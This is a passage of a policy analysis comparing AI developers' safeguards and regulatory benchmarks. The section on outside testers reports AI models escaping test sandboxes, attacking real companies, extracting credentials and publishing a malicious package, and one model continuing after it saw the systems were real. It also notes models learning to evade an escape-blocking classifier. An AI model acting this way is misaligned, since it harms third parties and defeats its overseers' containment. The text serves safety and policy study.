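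As late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what outside evaluators could publish, according to people familiar with the talks cited in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. Both companies feared that trade secrets would reach their rivals. By October 8, Anthropic had reportedly softened its position with some evaluators. Anthropic disputed that this account applied to all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

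Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems about equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic said it withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. It aims to share even those details where the need is strong enough, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

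METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices, and the company has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text.

These terms come close to the standard that Anthropic set for evaluators of frontier models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company named four requirements: enough expertise to notice when a test has failed, independence from the company, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. METR's independence is incomplete because Anthropic chose it and could presumably choose another evaluator next time.

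METR is also the only evaluator with these terms, which are the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Faculty, an AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture, is in the early stages of working with Anthropic on tests of its models. Because Anthropic's terms vary by evaluator, a regulator that wanted to copy METR's would have to specify the top tier.

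It is too early to judge the embedded team by its results. METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report on October 20 and November 5, soon after the announcement. The team works separately even from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic, so those reviews may not have used the new access at all.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will study. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's tests of model behaviour. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's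 researchers.

OpenAI's outside assessors can get model versions from different stages of training, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on what each evaluation needs. This is deep access by 2025 standards, but the limits are tighter than at Anthropic. Apollo has a team of six for four months, and OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose any refusal by OpenAI to confirm. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

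METR sets its own priorities in studying the OpenAI training run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the study's scope is smaller than METR had proposed. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring is waiting for agreement on what it will cover.

None of this amounts to the access that Altman promised, as thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The four assessors have no access to the company's internal chat, their engagements are short, and none is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made the same complaint. So did *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. These critics have reasons to be hard on the company, but their main point rests on terms that OpenAI and the assessors themselves published.

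OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, and Transluce expects to return in early 2027 with broader access. For now, Anthropic leads on how much an outside evaluator can see and how freely it can publish, while OpenAI gives a wider range of outside specialists access inside the company. Anthropic is the likely leader if outside evaluation is treated as a single area, but each company leads one part if a regulator splits it into depth and range. A composite benchmark would require a developer to give the terms METR has at Anthropic to a group of assessors as varied as OpenAI's.

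### Who leads in each area

This weakens the premise that leadership is divided among firms. Anthropic appears to lead in two of the three areas. In the third, it ties with OpenAI on written commitments, but the actual security of both is unknown. A composite of frontier developers' practice in these three broad areas might therefore differ little from Anthropic's own safeguards. The two benchmarks differ more if the pool includes Amazon, if the areas are narrower, or if OpenAI or Google DeepMind turns out to have better security than outsiders can now see.

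| Area | Apparent leader | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security in practice | None that outsiders can name | Companies' own statements, and one commentator's estimate of about RAND level 3 for all | None |
| Written commitments on containment | Amazon; Anthropic and OpenAI tie well behind it | Scores from Stelling and colleagues | Moderate for the commitments, low as a guide to practice |
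| Misuse classifiers | Anthropic | Its own published tests; the British comparison leaves the models unnamed | Low to moderate |
| Outside evaluation: depth of access and freedom to publish | Anthropic | Published terms for METR, and METR's critical reviews | Fairly high |
| Outside evaluation: range of evaluators | OpenAI | The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index and the four agreements of November 2026 | Moderate |

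## Can strength in one safeguard make up for weakness in another?

Strength in one safeguard can make up for weakness in another, but mostly only when both protect against the same route to harm, meaning a distinct way a catastrophe could happen. For example, a strong misuse classifier can compensate for weak monitoring of user accounts because both hinder misuse of the public service, but it doesn't stop a thief from copying the weights.

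### Separate routes

If a thief steals a model's weights and runs them elsewhere, the developer's classifier no longer protects the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives this as a reason to invest in security, and points out that a thief can often remove other safeguards by fine-tuning the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that thieves wouldn't face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage developers to be careful.

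To compare the two benchmarks, suppose that, without any safeguards, theft carries a 2% yearly risk of catastrophe and misuse carries 4%. Developer A has better security, and Developer B has better classifiers.

| | Theft stopped | Misuse stopped | Risk left from theft | Risk left from misuse | Total risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 90% | 50% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Developer B | 50% | 90% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
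| Composite | 90% | 90% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

B is safer overall, so its safeguards become the whole-developer benchmark. A lagging developer that has to match B could leave its security as weak as B's, and that weakness accounts for most of the remaining risk. Under the composite benchmark, the same developer would have less than half of B's risk.

Risks from separate routes add up, so a stronger safeguard on one route can partly make up for a weaker one on another. A developer that stopped 80% of theft and 75% of misuse would also leave a total risk of 1.4%, without matching B's classifiers. But even if B's classifiers were perfect, its weak security would still leave a 1.0% risk from theft, which is more than the composite leaves on both routes together.

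B beats A only because the example makes misuse the bigger danger. If the risk from theft were 8% instead of 2%, A would leave a 2.8% risk and B 4.4%, so A would become the benchmark. The composite would leave 1.2%, still the lowest of the three. Nobody knows the real figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so the risk can't be estimated from past cases. This uncertainty favours the composite, which leaves the least risk whichever route is more dangerous, provided that one company can run both leading safeguards at once.

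### Attackers who can choose

In the example, thieves and misusers are different people. An attacker capable of both theft and misuse would choose whichever was easier, so the weaker safeguard would matter even more.

Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, described a way to map such choices as a tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it branching out below. If the branches are alternatives, reaching the goal costs as much as the cheapest branch. If they are steps that must all succeed, their costs add up.

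One of Schneier's trees is for breaking into a safe. Without special equipment, the cheapest attack is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner paid that person more, the bribe might rise to $80,000, but an attacker could still open the safe for $60,000 by hiring thugs to threaten the person.

The same thing happens with A and B. Suppose an attacker can try either theft or misuse, using the same resources, and wants whichever is more likely to work. The attacker would choose misuse against A and theft against B, with a 50% chance of success in each case. The chance against the composite is 10%. A's excellent security and B's excellent classifiers make no difference here, because the attacker avoids them.

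Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, analysed shared goods whose supply equals the smallest individual contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer systems and illustrated it with a city wall that is only as good as its lowest point. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (2015) expresses the risk to a computer network as exp(−min x), where x lists the investment in protecting each computer, so only the smallest investment affects the risk.

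None of these works discusses standards for AI developers, so applying them to the safeguards inside one company is an inference. That inference also supports the composite less fully than it first seems to. In a weakest-link problem, any effort above the lowest level is wasted, so the sensible plan is to make all the links equally strong. A developer that does this can fall short of the best practice on some routes. If the industry's best classifiers stopped only 60% of misuse, an attacker free to pick any route would pick misuse, and a lagging developer could let its protection against theft fall from 90% to 60% without making that attacker's job any easier.

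Varian's legal conclusion also doesn't require maximum effort. He finds that making people pay whenever a weakest-link system fails doesn't generally produce the right amount of effort. He concludes that courts should instead set a level of due care, at the point beyond which more effort isn't worthwhile, and hold liable only those who fall below it.

Few attackers can choose freely among the routes. Schneier stresses that skill, money and willingness to take risks determine which branches an attacker can use. An amateur can type requests into a public chatbot but would have little hope of breaking into a well-guarded data centre, while a state's hackers might manage both. The risk from the state therefore depends on the weakest route, while the risks from attackers with only one route add up as in the table. Under either calculation, a laggard that copies B's security remains badly exposed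 to theft.

### Layers on one route

Several safeguards can protect the same route, so an attacker has to get past all of them. This is called defence in depth, and it is often compared to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where something gets through only if the holes line up. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says that AI developers rely on layers because no single safeguard has proved sufficient. It repeats the four layers from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*: changes to training, protections at deployment, monitoring after release, and society's resilience. Developers don't control all of these, since resilience includes measures like screening orders for synthetic DNA.

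In a second invented example, two developers each have two layers of protection against misuse. Developer C's classifier stops 90% of attempts, and its account monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across a user's conversations, stops 50%. Suppose that getting past one layer makes it no easier or harder to get past the other. Then 10% of attempts get past the classifier and half of those get past the monitoring, so 5% get through. Developer D's classifier stops 50% and its monitoring stops 90%, so it also lets through 5%. A composite that combined C's classifier with D's monitoring would let through 1%.

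A lagging developer could be as safe as C and D without matching the best safeguard of either. If its classifier and its monitoring each stopped 77.6% of attempts, 22.4% would get past the classifier and 22.4% of those would get past the monitoring, so 5% of all attempts would get through. It could match the composite with a third layer, because three independent safeguards that each stop 78.5% of attempts let through only 1%.

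The whole-developer benchmark also does badly here. If a regulator used C's scores as the standard, D would fail on its classifier despite being just as safe as C.

One formula covers both examples. Let r(k) be the yearly risk from route k without safeguards, and let q(k,l) be the share of attempts that get past layer l on that route. If the layers fail independently, the remaining risk is

R = the sum over all routes of r(k)·q(k,1)·q(k,2)·…·q(k,L),

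where L is the number of layers on the route. Within a route the shares multiply. Halving any one of them halves the risk from that route, and it doesn't matter which one the developer improves. Between routes the risks add, so an improvement on one leaves the risk from the others as it was.

The case for area-by-area standards is therefore strong for safeguards that block different routes to harm, and weaker for safeguards that block the same route. A regulator has good reason to require leading protection against both theft and misuse. It has less reason to demand the industry's best classifier from a company whose classifier and monitoring together let through as little misuse as any competitor's. For layers like these, it makes more sense to set one standard for the whole route.

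Published ratings don't always make this distinction. Stelling and colleagues score containment separately from deployment measures, which cover misuse, but their overall scores are weighted averages, so strength in one can offset weakness in the other. Amazon had the highest containment score, 74%, but scored between 10% and 30% on deployment measures. Anthropic scored 40% on both. A simple average of the two would put Amazon ahead, at 42% to 52%, even though its commitments on misuse are weaker.

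Stelling and colleagues allow substitutes on some criteria by scoring a company on the better of two approaches to the same objective. For example, a company that doesn't run robust evaluations itself can still get full marks if it has outsiders run them.

### Telling routes from layers

A strong safeguard can make up for a weak one only against attacks that have to get past both. Model weights can be stolen by many routes, and RAND's study of weight security lists 38 methods of attack. Staff vetting does little against a hacker in another country, and a firewall does little against an employee who already has access to the weights, so neither makes up for the other, although a typical rating would put both under "weight security".

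A list of routes can also leave one out. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal the techniques and know-how behind AI systems. This knowledge could in some cases make dangerous capabilities easier to develop. Limits on how fast data can leave a company's machines make model weights harder to copy, but they wouldn't stop an employee from describing a valuable technique in conversation. A composite could include the best weight security in the industry and still leave this route almost open.

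### Layers that fail together

The calculations for C, D and the laggard assume that the layers fail independently, but real ones may not. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this matters with an example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail at the same time, in which case nine of the ten add nothing.

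Dung and Mai checked seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions that might make them fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses. Their analysis was theoretical and didn't cover misuse classifiers or account monitoring, which could easily share weaknesses too. If both rely on reading what the user writes, an encoded request might get past both.

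At the extreme, every attack that gets past the stronger layer also gets past the weaker one. This changes the second example considerably.

| | Classifier stops | Monitoring stops | Gets through if failures are independent | Gets through if failures overlap completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer C | 90% | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| Developer D | 50% | 90% | 5% | 10% |
| Laggard | 77.6% | 77.6% | 5% | 22.4% |
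| Composite | 90% | 90% | 1% | 10% |

When two safeguards overlap completely, only the better one counts. Varian compares this to a city with several walls, where only the highest one matters. The laggard's two middling safeguards now let through more than twice as much as C's or D's. The composite also loses its advantage, so a laggard could match it with just one leading measure, either the classifier or the monitoring.

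Because safeguards overlap, they need to be tested together. A regulator could have skilled attackers try to get past all of a company's protections against misuse, much as the UK AI Security Institute's experts do when they search for universal jailbreaks. A company that wants to offset a weak classifier with strong monitoring would have to show that the combination works against the same attacks.

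Companies can also choose layers that are less likely to fail together. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, recommends safeguards that rely on partly independent observations, models and authority. To prevent misuse, for example, a company could combine a classifier that reads the conversation with checks on the customer's identity. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that tends to fail when the others do. The best classifier and the best monitoring in the industry may therefore not be the best pair, since both could miss the same misuse.

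### Safeguards that protect several routes

Some safeguards work on more than one route, which weakens the case for giving each route its own. If a developer removes dangerous material from the training data, the model can provide less information about weapons, whether to a customer or to someone who has stolen it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which such filtering was ten times as effective at preventing harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training, though it may also reduce useful abilities.

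Suppose Developer B, from the first example, halved the risk on both routes by filtering its training data. Its total risk would fall from 1.4% to 0.7%, close to the composite's 0.6%, with no improvement in its security. Strength in filtering would make up for most of B's weakness against theft.

Weight security can also guard against more than one route to harm, because it may help to contain an AI system that attacks the computers it runs on. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank ways of improving AI security, and it placed studying such attacks fifth for cost-effectiveness.

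The formula can account for this if a regulator counts the safeguard on every route it protects. B would then get full credit for its filtering. But a composite with the same filtering would leave only 0.3%, and the remaining difference would come entirely from B's weaker security. Filtering reduces what a thief can do with the model but doesn't make the model harder to steal.

Relying on one safeguard for several routes is also risky, because its failure weakens the protection on all of them at once. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cautions that unlearning, a related method that removes knowledge from a model after training, can be less effective on models that are good at learning from their prompts, because they can regain the missing knowledge if a user supplies it. A determined thief might also supply the missing knowledge to a model trained on filtered data.

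### Routes that a developer doesn't face

A developer may not need a strong safeguard if it has largely closed the same route to harm in another way. Suppose Developer A offers its model only to invited users, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5, and that this cuts the risk of misuse from 4% to 0.4% before the classifiers do anything. A's mediocre classifiers would then cut that risk to 0.2%. Adding the 0.2% risk from theft would bring A's total to 0.4%, lower than the composite's 0.6%. Matching B's classifiers would reduce A's total only to 0.24%, possibly at great expense.

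Restricted access is best treated as another layer of protection against misuse, and a developer should get credit for it as long as the restriction lasts. The developer would still have to show that the restriction works, since an invited user could have bad intentions or lose control of an account. It would also need stronger classifiers before opening the model to the public. Restricting access doesn't protect the model's weights from theft, and they are worth stealing even if only employees can use the model.

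A composite built from companies that keep their weights private would be a poor fit for developers that publish theirs. Once the weights are public, there is nothing left to steal, and users can remove the classifiers. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, though, classifiers still help prevent accidental misuse and deter less skilled attackers.

Developers that publish their models' weights shouldn't be held to a lower standard. Publishing the weights gives everyone what a thief would have taken, so the developer should have to show that the model is safe enough without protections that users can remove. Some researchers are trying to build safeguards that take nearly as much work to remove as retraining the model would, but nobody has yet made them reliable. Publication also can't be undone, because people keep copies. The developer therefore has to do its testing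 before release, and it needs good weight security until then, or a thief could get the model before anyone knows whether it is safe to publish.

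## Could one developer run every leading safeguard at once?

The calculations that favour the composite depend on one company being able to run all the leading safeguards at the same time. A rich developer could probably run most of them, though it would need time to make some of them compatible. The strongest argument for the whole-developer benchmark is that it doesn't depend on this. If one company already runs a set of safeguards, the whole set fits within one budget and one workforce and leaves a product that customers still buy, whereas three companies that each lead in one area show only that each safeguard is possible separately.

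A single developer can reach any real developer's row of scores, because one already has. The composite takes its scores from several rows, so it may be out of reach for any single developer. Suppose leading weight security costs $50 million a year, leading classifiers $45 million and leading outside evaluation $40 million, and no developer can spend more than $100 million a year. Any two fit the budget, but all three cost $135 million.

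Stelling and colleagues have the same doubt about their own peer ceiling of 54%. They say it is unclear whether practices effective at one company would transfer to another.

However, a working set of safeguards shows only what a company of that size can do. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, and a much smaller developer might be unable to run even Anthropic's existing safeguards. A company can also run several safeguards side by side without noticing a gap between them, as Anthropic discovered in July 2026.

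### Practices that depend on each other

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts explained in the 1990s why a practice that succeeds at one firm may fail at another. They called practices complementary when doing more of one raises the benefit of doing more of the other. Account monitoring, which produces alerts, and a team of investigators, who follow the alerts up, are a likely example. Let V(m, t) be the share of misuse that a company prevents, where m is 1 if it has monitoring and 0 if it doesn't, and t is the same for the team. The two are complementary if

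V(1,1) − V(0,1) > V(1,0) − V(0,0).

The left side is what monitoring adds at a company with investigators, and the right side is what it adds at a company without them. Suppose monitoring alone prevents 5% of misuse, investigators alone prevent 5%, and both together prevent 60%. Monitoring then adds 55 percentage points if the company has investigators, but only 5 if it doesn't. A lagging company that copied only the monitoring would get a twelfth of the leader's benefit from using both.

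Milgrom and Roberts applied this idea to Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment that paid factory workers by the piece. Any rival could have copied the piece rates, but they would probably have done much less good without Lincoln's bonuses, job security and promotion from within.

This supports the whole-developer benchmark up to a point. A laggard that matches one company in every area is more likely to have practices that fit together than one that takes its monitoring from one leader and its investigators from another. But any benchmark leaves out whatever the raters didn't score, such as how a company pays its engineers or how it built its computing systems. Complementarity can also favour the composite, because if leading safeguards strengthen each other, a developer with all of them is safer than one would expect from their separate scores.

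### Outside testers and containment

Outside evaluation is likely to conflict with security, since it adds to the people and systems that a developer has to keep secure. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and reported that in six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

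All three incidents involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, one of Anthropic's outside evaluators. The models had to find a piece of secret information by breaking into a fictional company's computers. Anthropic told them in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

In the most serious incident, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised that the system was real in all four runs of that test, but never stopped for that reason. In another incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one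 company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Two safeguards conflicted here. To find out what a model can do, evaluators need to run it without the classifiers that would normally block an attack, so the test environment has to contain the model instead. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of that environment.

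Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it began the review, and had resumed the external ones by August 31. During the halt, it avoided further accidents by giving up outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities.

Evaluators who test such models with weaker cyber safeguards must now follow stricter rules. By default, the test runs in a hardened sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with no internet access, and the evaluator checks the isolation before each evaluation. The evaluator also has the model try to escape under close supervision, states in every prompt what is off limits, and runs a monitor that can end the test. These rules add work for everyone involved, but they allow outsiders to test the models under containment.

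A smaller conflict remains between realistic testing and containment, because some tests are realistic only if the model can use the internet. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. For tests like this, Anthropic says it will work out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop such actions. If they can't, they will have to choose between a realistic test and a contained one.

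The July incidents are weak evidence that outside evaluation makes weights easier to steal, because the tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems. Outside access can also improve security. Anthropic credits the American and British government institutes with having "materially improved the security of our systems", and METR found new vulnerabilities when it attacked the company's internal systems in March 2026.

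Safeguards can conflict during training too. After the incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks a model when it tries to escape from a test environment. A model trained with reinforcement learning under this classifier might learn to evade it, so Anthropic modified the classifier before using it in training. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or a newer version of the classifier.

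### Monitoring and privacy

Skilled attackers can spread their work over many sessions and accounts so that each request looks harmless on its own. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A developer has to store and compare conversations to spot such a pattern. But many business customers want zero data retention, which means the developer doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request.

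On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began to keep this data for 30 days when business customers used its most capable models, including customers who previously had zero retention. According to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, the company admitted that the policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI instead repeated its promise not to keep eligible customers' data. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* lists data retention among several reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter.

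During those months, a composite of the leading safeguards could have included contradictory requirements. The Future of Life Institute counts user privacy among its indicators. A regulator that set one standard for monitoring and another for privacy might have required developers both to keep records for 30 days, as Anthropic did, and to keep none, as OpenAI did.

OpenAI and Anthropic then each looked for a way to have both. OpenAI began testing a system that looks for misuse across related requests and sends the company only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on a different design, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage for 30 days, and the customer can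 hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans them from time to time for signs of an attack. If it finds any, the customer gets an alert with details and decides what to do. Anthropic also gets an alert, but its staff can't read the conversations.

An early version came out on November 23, more than five months after the 30-day policy took effect. In the meantime, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero retention on its Fable models until the new system was ready, putting their privacy ahead of this kind of monitoring.

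The new design removes much of the conflict. It should work well if a thief has stolen a bank's credentials, since the bank has a strong reason to investigate. It is weaker if the customer itself is misusing the model, because the customer controls the evidence and Anthropic's investigators can't examine it. A regulator that wants the developer's staff to review suspicious conversations would still have to limit what companies can promise about privacy.

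### The cost of classifiers

Classifiers use computing power and refuse some harmless requests, but both problems have shrunk quickly. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, published in January 2025, described a version that raised the cost of running the model by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, published a year later, compared four systems. The table shows how much computation each system uses as a share of what the oldest system uses. A serious flaw is an attack method that got useful answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

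| System | Relative computing cost | Serious flaws found per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe that passes suspicious cases to a classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

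The newest system is cheap to run because its probe, a small calculation, uses activity already inside the model as it writes. In a month of real traffic, the probe passed only about 5.5% of exchanges to the more expensive classifier. If the oldest system in the table cost about as much to run as the January 2025 version, the newest would add less than 1% to the cost of running the model. This estimate is rough because the two older systems weren't identical.

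The newest system also had the lowest rate of serious flaws, so Anthropic didn't have to give up protection to lower costs. But this is weak evidence that it is the most secure of the four. Testers found 13 serious flaws in the oldest system but only two, five and one in the others, too few to rank those three with confidence.

The newest system refuses 0.05% of ordinary requests, or about 500 in every million. Scientists may face more than their share of these refusals, since the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did in the researchers' tests. The figures cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a developer that adds classifiers for hacking or other dangers will refuse more requests.

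These savings may not transfer easily to other developers. A probe reads the internal activity of one model, so another developer couldn't just install Anthropic's. It could use the published method, but it would need to train a probe for its own model and pay people to attack it.

### Staff and money

Less is known about the total cost of safety to a developer. Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that the company's IPO prospectus gives no figure for spending on safety research. Anthropic has said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. The share was 12% for research driven by AI systems, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Neither figure covers guarding the weights or running classifiers for customers.

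The best staffing figure comes from a security campaign that Anthropic began in April 2026. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

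For a company of Anthropic's size, the salaries are a minor expense. Assuming each of the 150 engineers costs $1 million a year, three months of their work would cost about $38 million, or 0.2% of the company's revenue for the first half of 2026. Anthropic probably lost more by taking them off other work. It also delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express, and a delay can lose customers to a rival.

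The same costs would be much harder for a small developer to afford. Running classifiers costs more as the number of requests grows, so a company with few customers pays little for them. The cost of securing model weights doesn't fall in the same way, because a dangerous model needs strong protection from theft however few people use it.

### Conflict, cost or failure to adopt

A developer may lack a safeguard that another developer has for any of three reasons. The safeguard may conflict with another one, so that having one makes the other worse no matter how much the developer spends. The safeguards may be compatible but too expensive to run together. Or the developer may not have adopted the safeguard even though it could afford it and it would fit with everything else the developer does.

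Most of the gap in safety framework commitments probably exists because companies have not adopted available practices. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may not be using mature practices for risk governance, and that good methods for risk analysis may not exist yet.

The table uses their scores to show how far the median developer and Anthropic are below the peer ceiling in each dimension, and how far the ceiling is below full marks.

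| Dimension | Median to peer ceiling | Anthropic to peer ceiling | Peer ceiling to full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 55 points | 26 points | 25 points |
| Risk treatment | 33 points | 13 points | 46 points |
| Risk identification | 31 points | 21 points | 53 points |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 22 points | 18 points | 61 points |

Every provision that counts towards the ceiling already appears in at least one company's framework, so a lack of methods is a poor excuse for falling below it. A lack of methods may well explain why the ceiling for risk analysis is so low, though. Governance accounts for 39% of the median developer's combined shortfall across the four dimensions, and a third of Anthropic's.

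Few of the governance measures conflict. A company can have a senior executive in charge of risk, an internal audit team and a way for staff to report concerns anonymously without any of them making the others harder to run. Yet the median score for having such an executive was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Cost is unlikely to explain low scores at the richest companies, such as Google DeepMind and Meta, which scored 12% and 15% on governance, below the median of 20%.

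Stelling and colleagues point out that some of these companies may have good governance that their frameworks don't describe. In that case the remedy would take even less work. But promising an audit is much easier than carrying one out well, so the scores may make the composite look easier to achieve than it is.

For safeguards in operation, cost seems to be a bigger obstacle than incompatibility. External cyber testing conflicted with containment for less than six weeks, while monitoring and privacy took more than five months to reconcile. In both cases, engineers removed most of the conflict by redesigning the safeguards. Conflict remains only for tests that need the open internet and for customers who won't let the developer's staff read their conversations. However, these examples come mainly from Anthropic, and a company is more likely to publicise a conflict it has solved than one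 it hasn't.

Some of the cost also depends on what competitors do. Anthropic's data policy was risky for its business partly because customers could go to OpenAI. The risk would have been smaller if a regulator had required both companies to do the same monitoring.

### A trial of joint feasibility

No company has set out to run a full composite, but a regulator could arrange a trial with a willing developer. They would start by checking the written requirements for contradictions. The 13 sub-areas used by Stelling and colleagues make 78 pairs, which a small team could check in detail, while the 65 criteria make 2,080. Checking pairs isn't enough, because a company may be able to afford any two of three safeguards but not all three, as in the $100 million budget example.

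The developer closest to the composite would then add the missing safeguards one at a time. In late 2026 that is probably Anthropic, which already has what appear to be the leading classifiers and the deepest access for an outside evaluator. It would need to use as wide a range of evaluators as OpenAI does and adopt containment measures as firm as those Amazon promises.

After each addition, outside testers would measure all the safeguards again. They could record how long experts take to get past the classifiers, how many harmless requests the model refuses, how far an intruder gets towards the weights, and whether evaluators can still do their work. Two safeguards conflict if adding one lowers the other's score and more money or staff doesn't restore it, and they are complementary if the other's score rises. The developer would also track computing costs, staff time and any projects it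 had to postpone.

The trial should include the release of a new model, when engineers are busiest and outside testers need the most access. The regulator and the developer should agree beforehand on how large a drop in a score counts as a conflict, since a developer that dislikes a safeguard has an interest in finding a conflict. A second developer, preferably smaller and with different customers, should then repeat the trial, because success at Anthropic alone would not show whether the safeguards work elsewhere.

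If two safeguards did conflict, the trial would also show the best combination of them that a real company had managed to run. The regulator could then replace the two separate leading scores in the composite with that combination's scores.

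## Who is best overall, and which leads are real?

Both benchmarks depend on accurate scores for developers, and today's ratings are too rough to settle either one precisely. Anthropic is probably the best developer overall, but a modest change in the weights of the most detailed rating would put OpenAI ahead. The composite doesn't need weights because it sets a separate standard for each area, but it is more vulnerable to overly generous scores and to promises that companies haven't carried out.

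### Choosing the weights

A total score needs a weight for each area, and raters have no agreed way to set these weights. Stelling and colleagues weighted each criterion by their own judgement of its importance. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed seven criteria without weights, though they conceded that the criteria are unlikely to be equally important.

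The choice decides who comes first in the SaferAI study. Across risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and risk governance, Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49, and OpenAI scored 32, 28, 38 and 35. With equal weights, Anthropic leads by 34.25 to 33.25. Now let governance have a weight of g and let the other three dimensions share the rest equally. The totals are

Anthropic: (1 − g)·(26 + 21 + 41)/3 + 49g

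OpenAI: (1 − g)·(32 + 28 + 38)/3 + 35g.

Anthropic's lead is therefore 14g − 3.33(1 − g), where g is the weight given to governance. If that weight is below about 19%, instead of 25%, OpenAI is the best developer overall. Risk management theory doesn't establish that 25% is a better choice than 15%.

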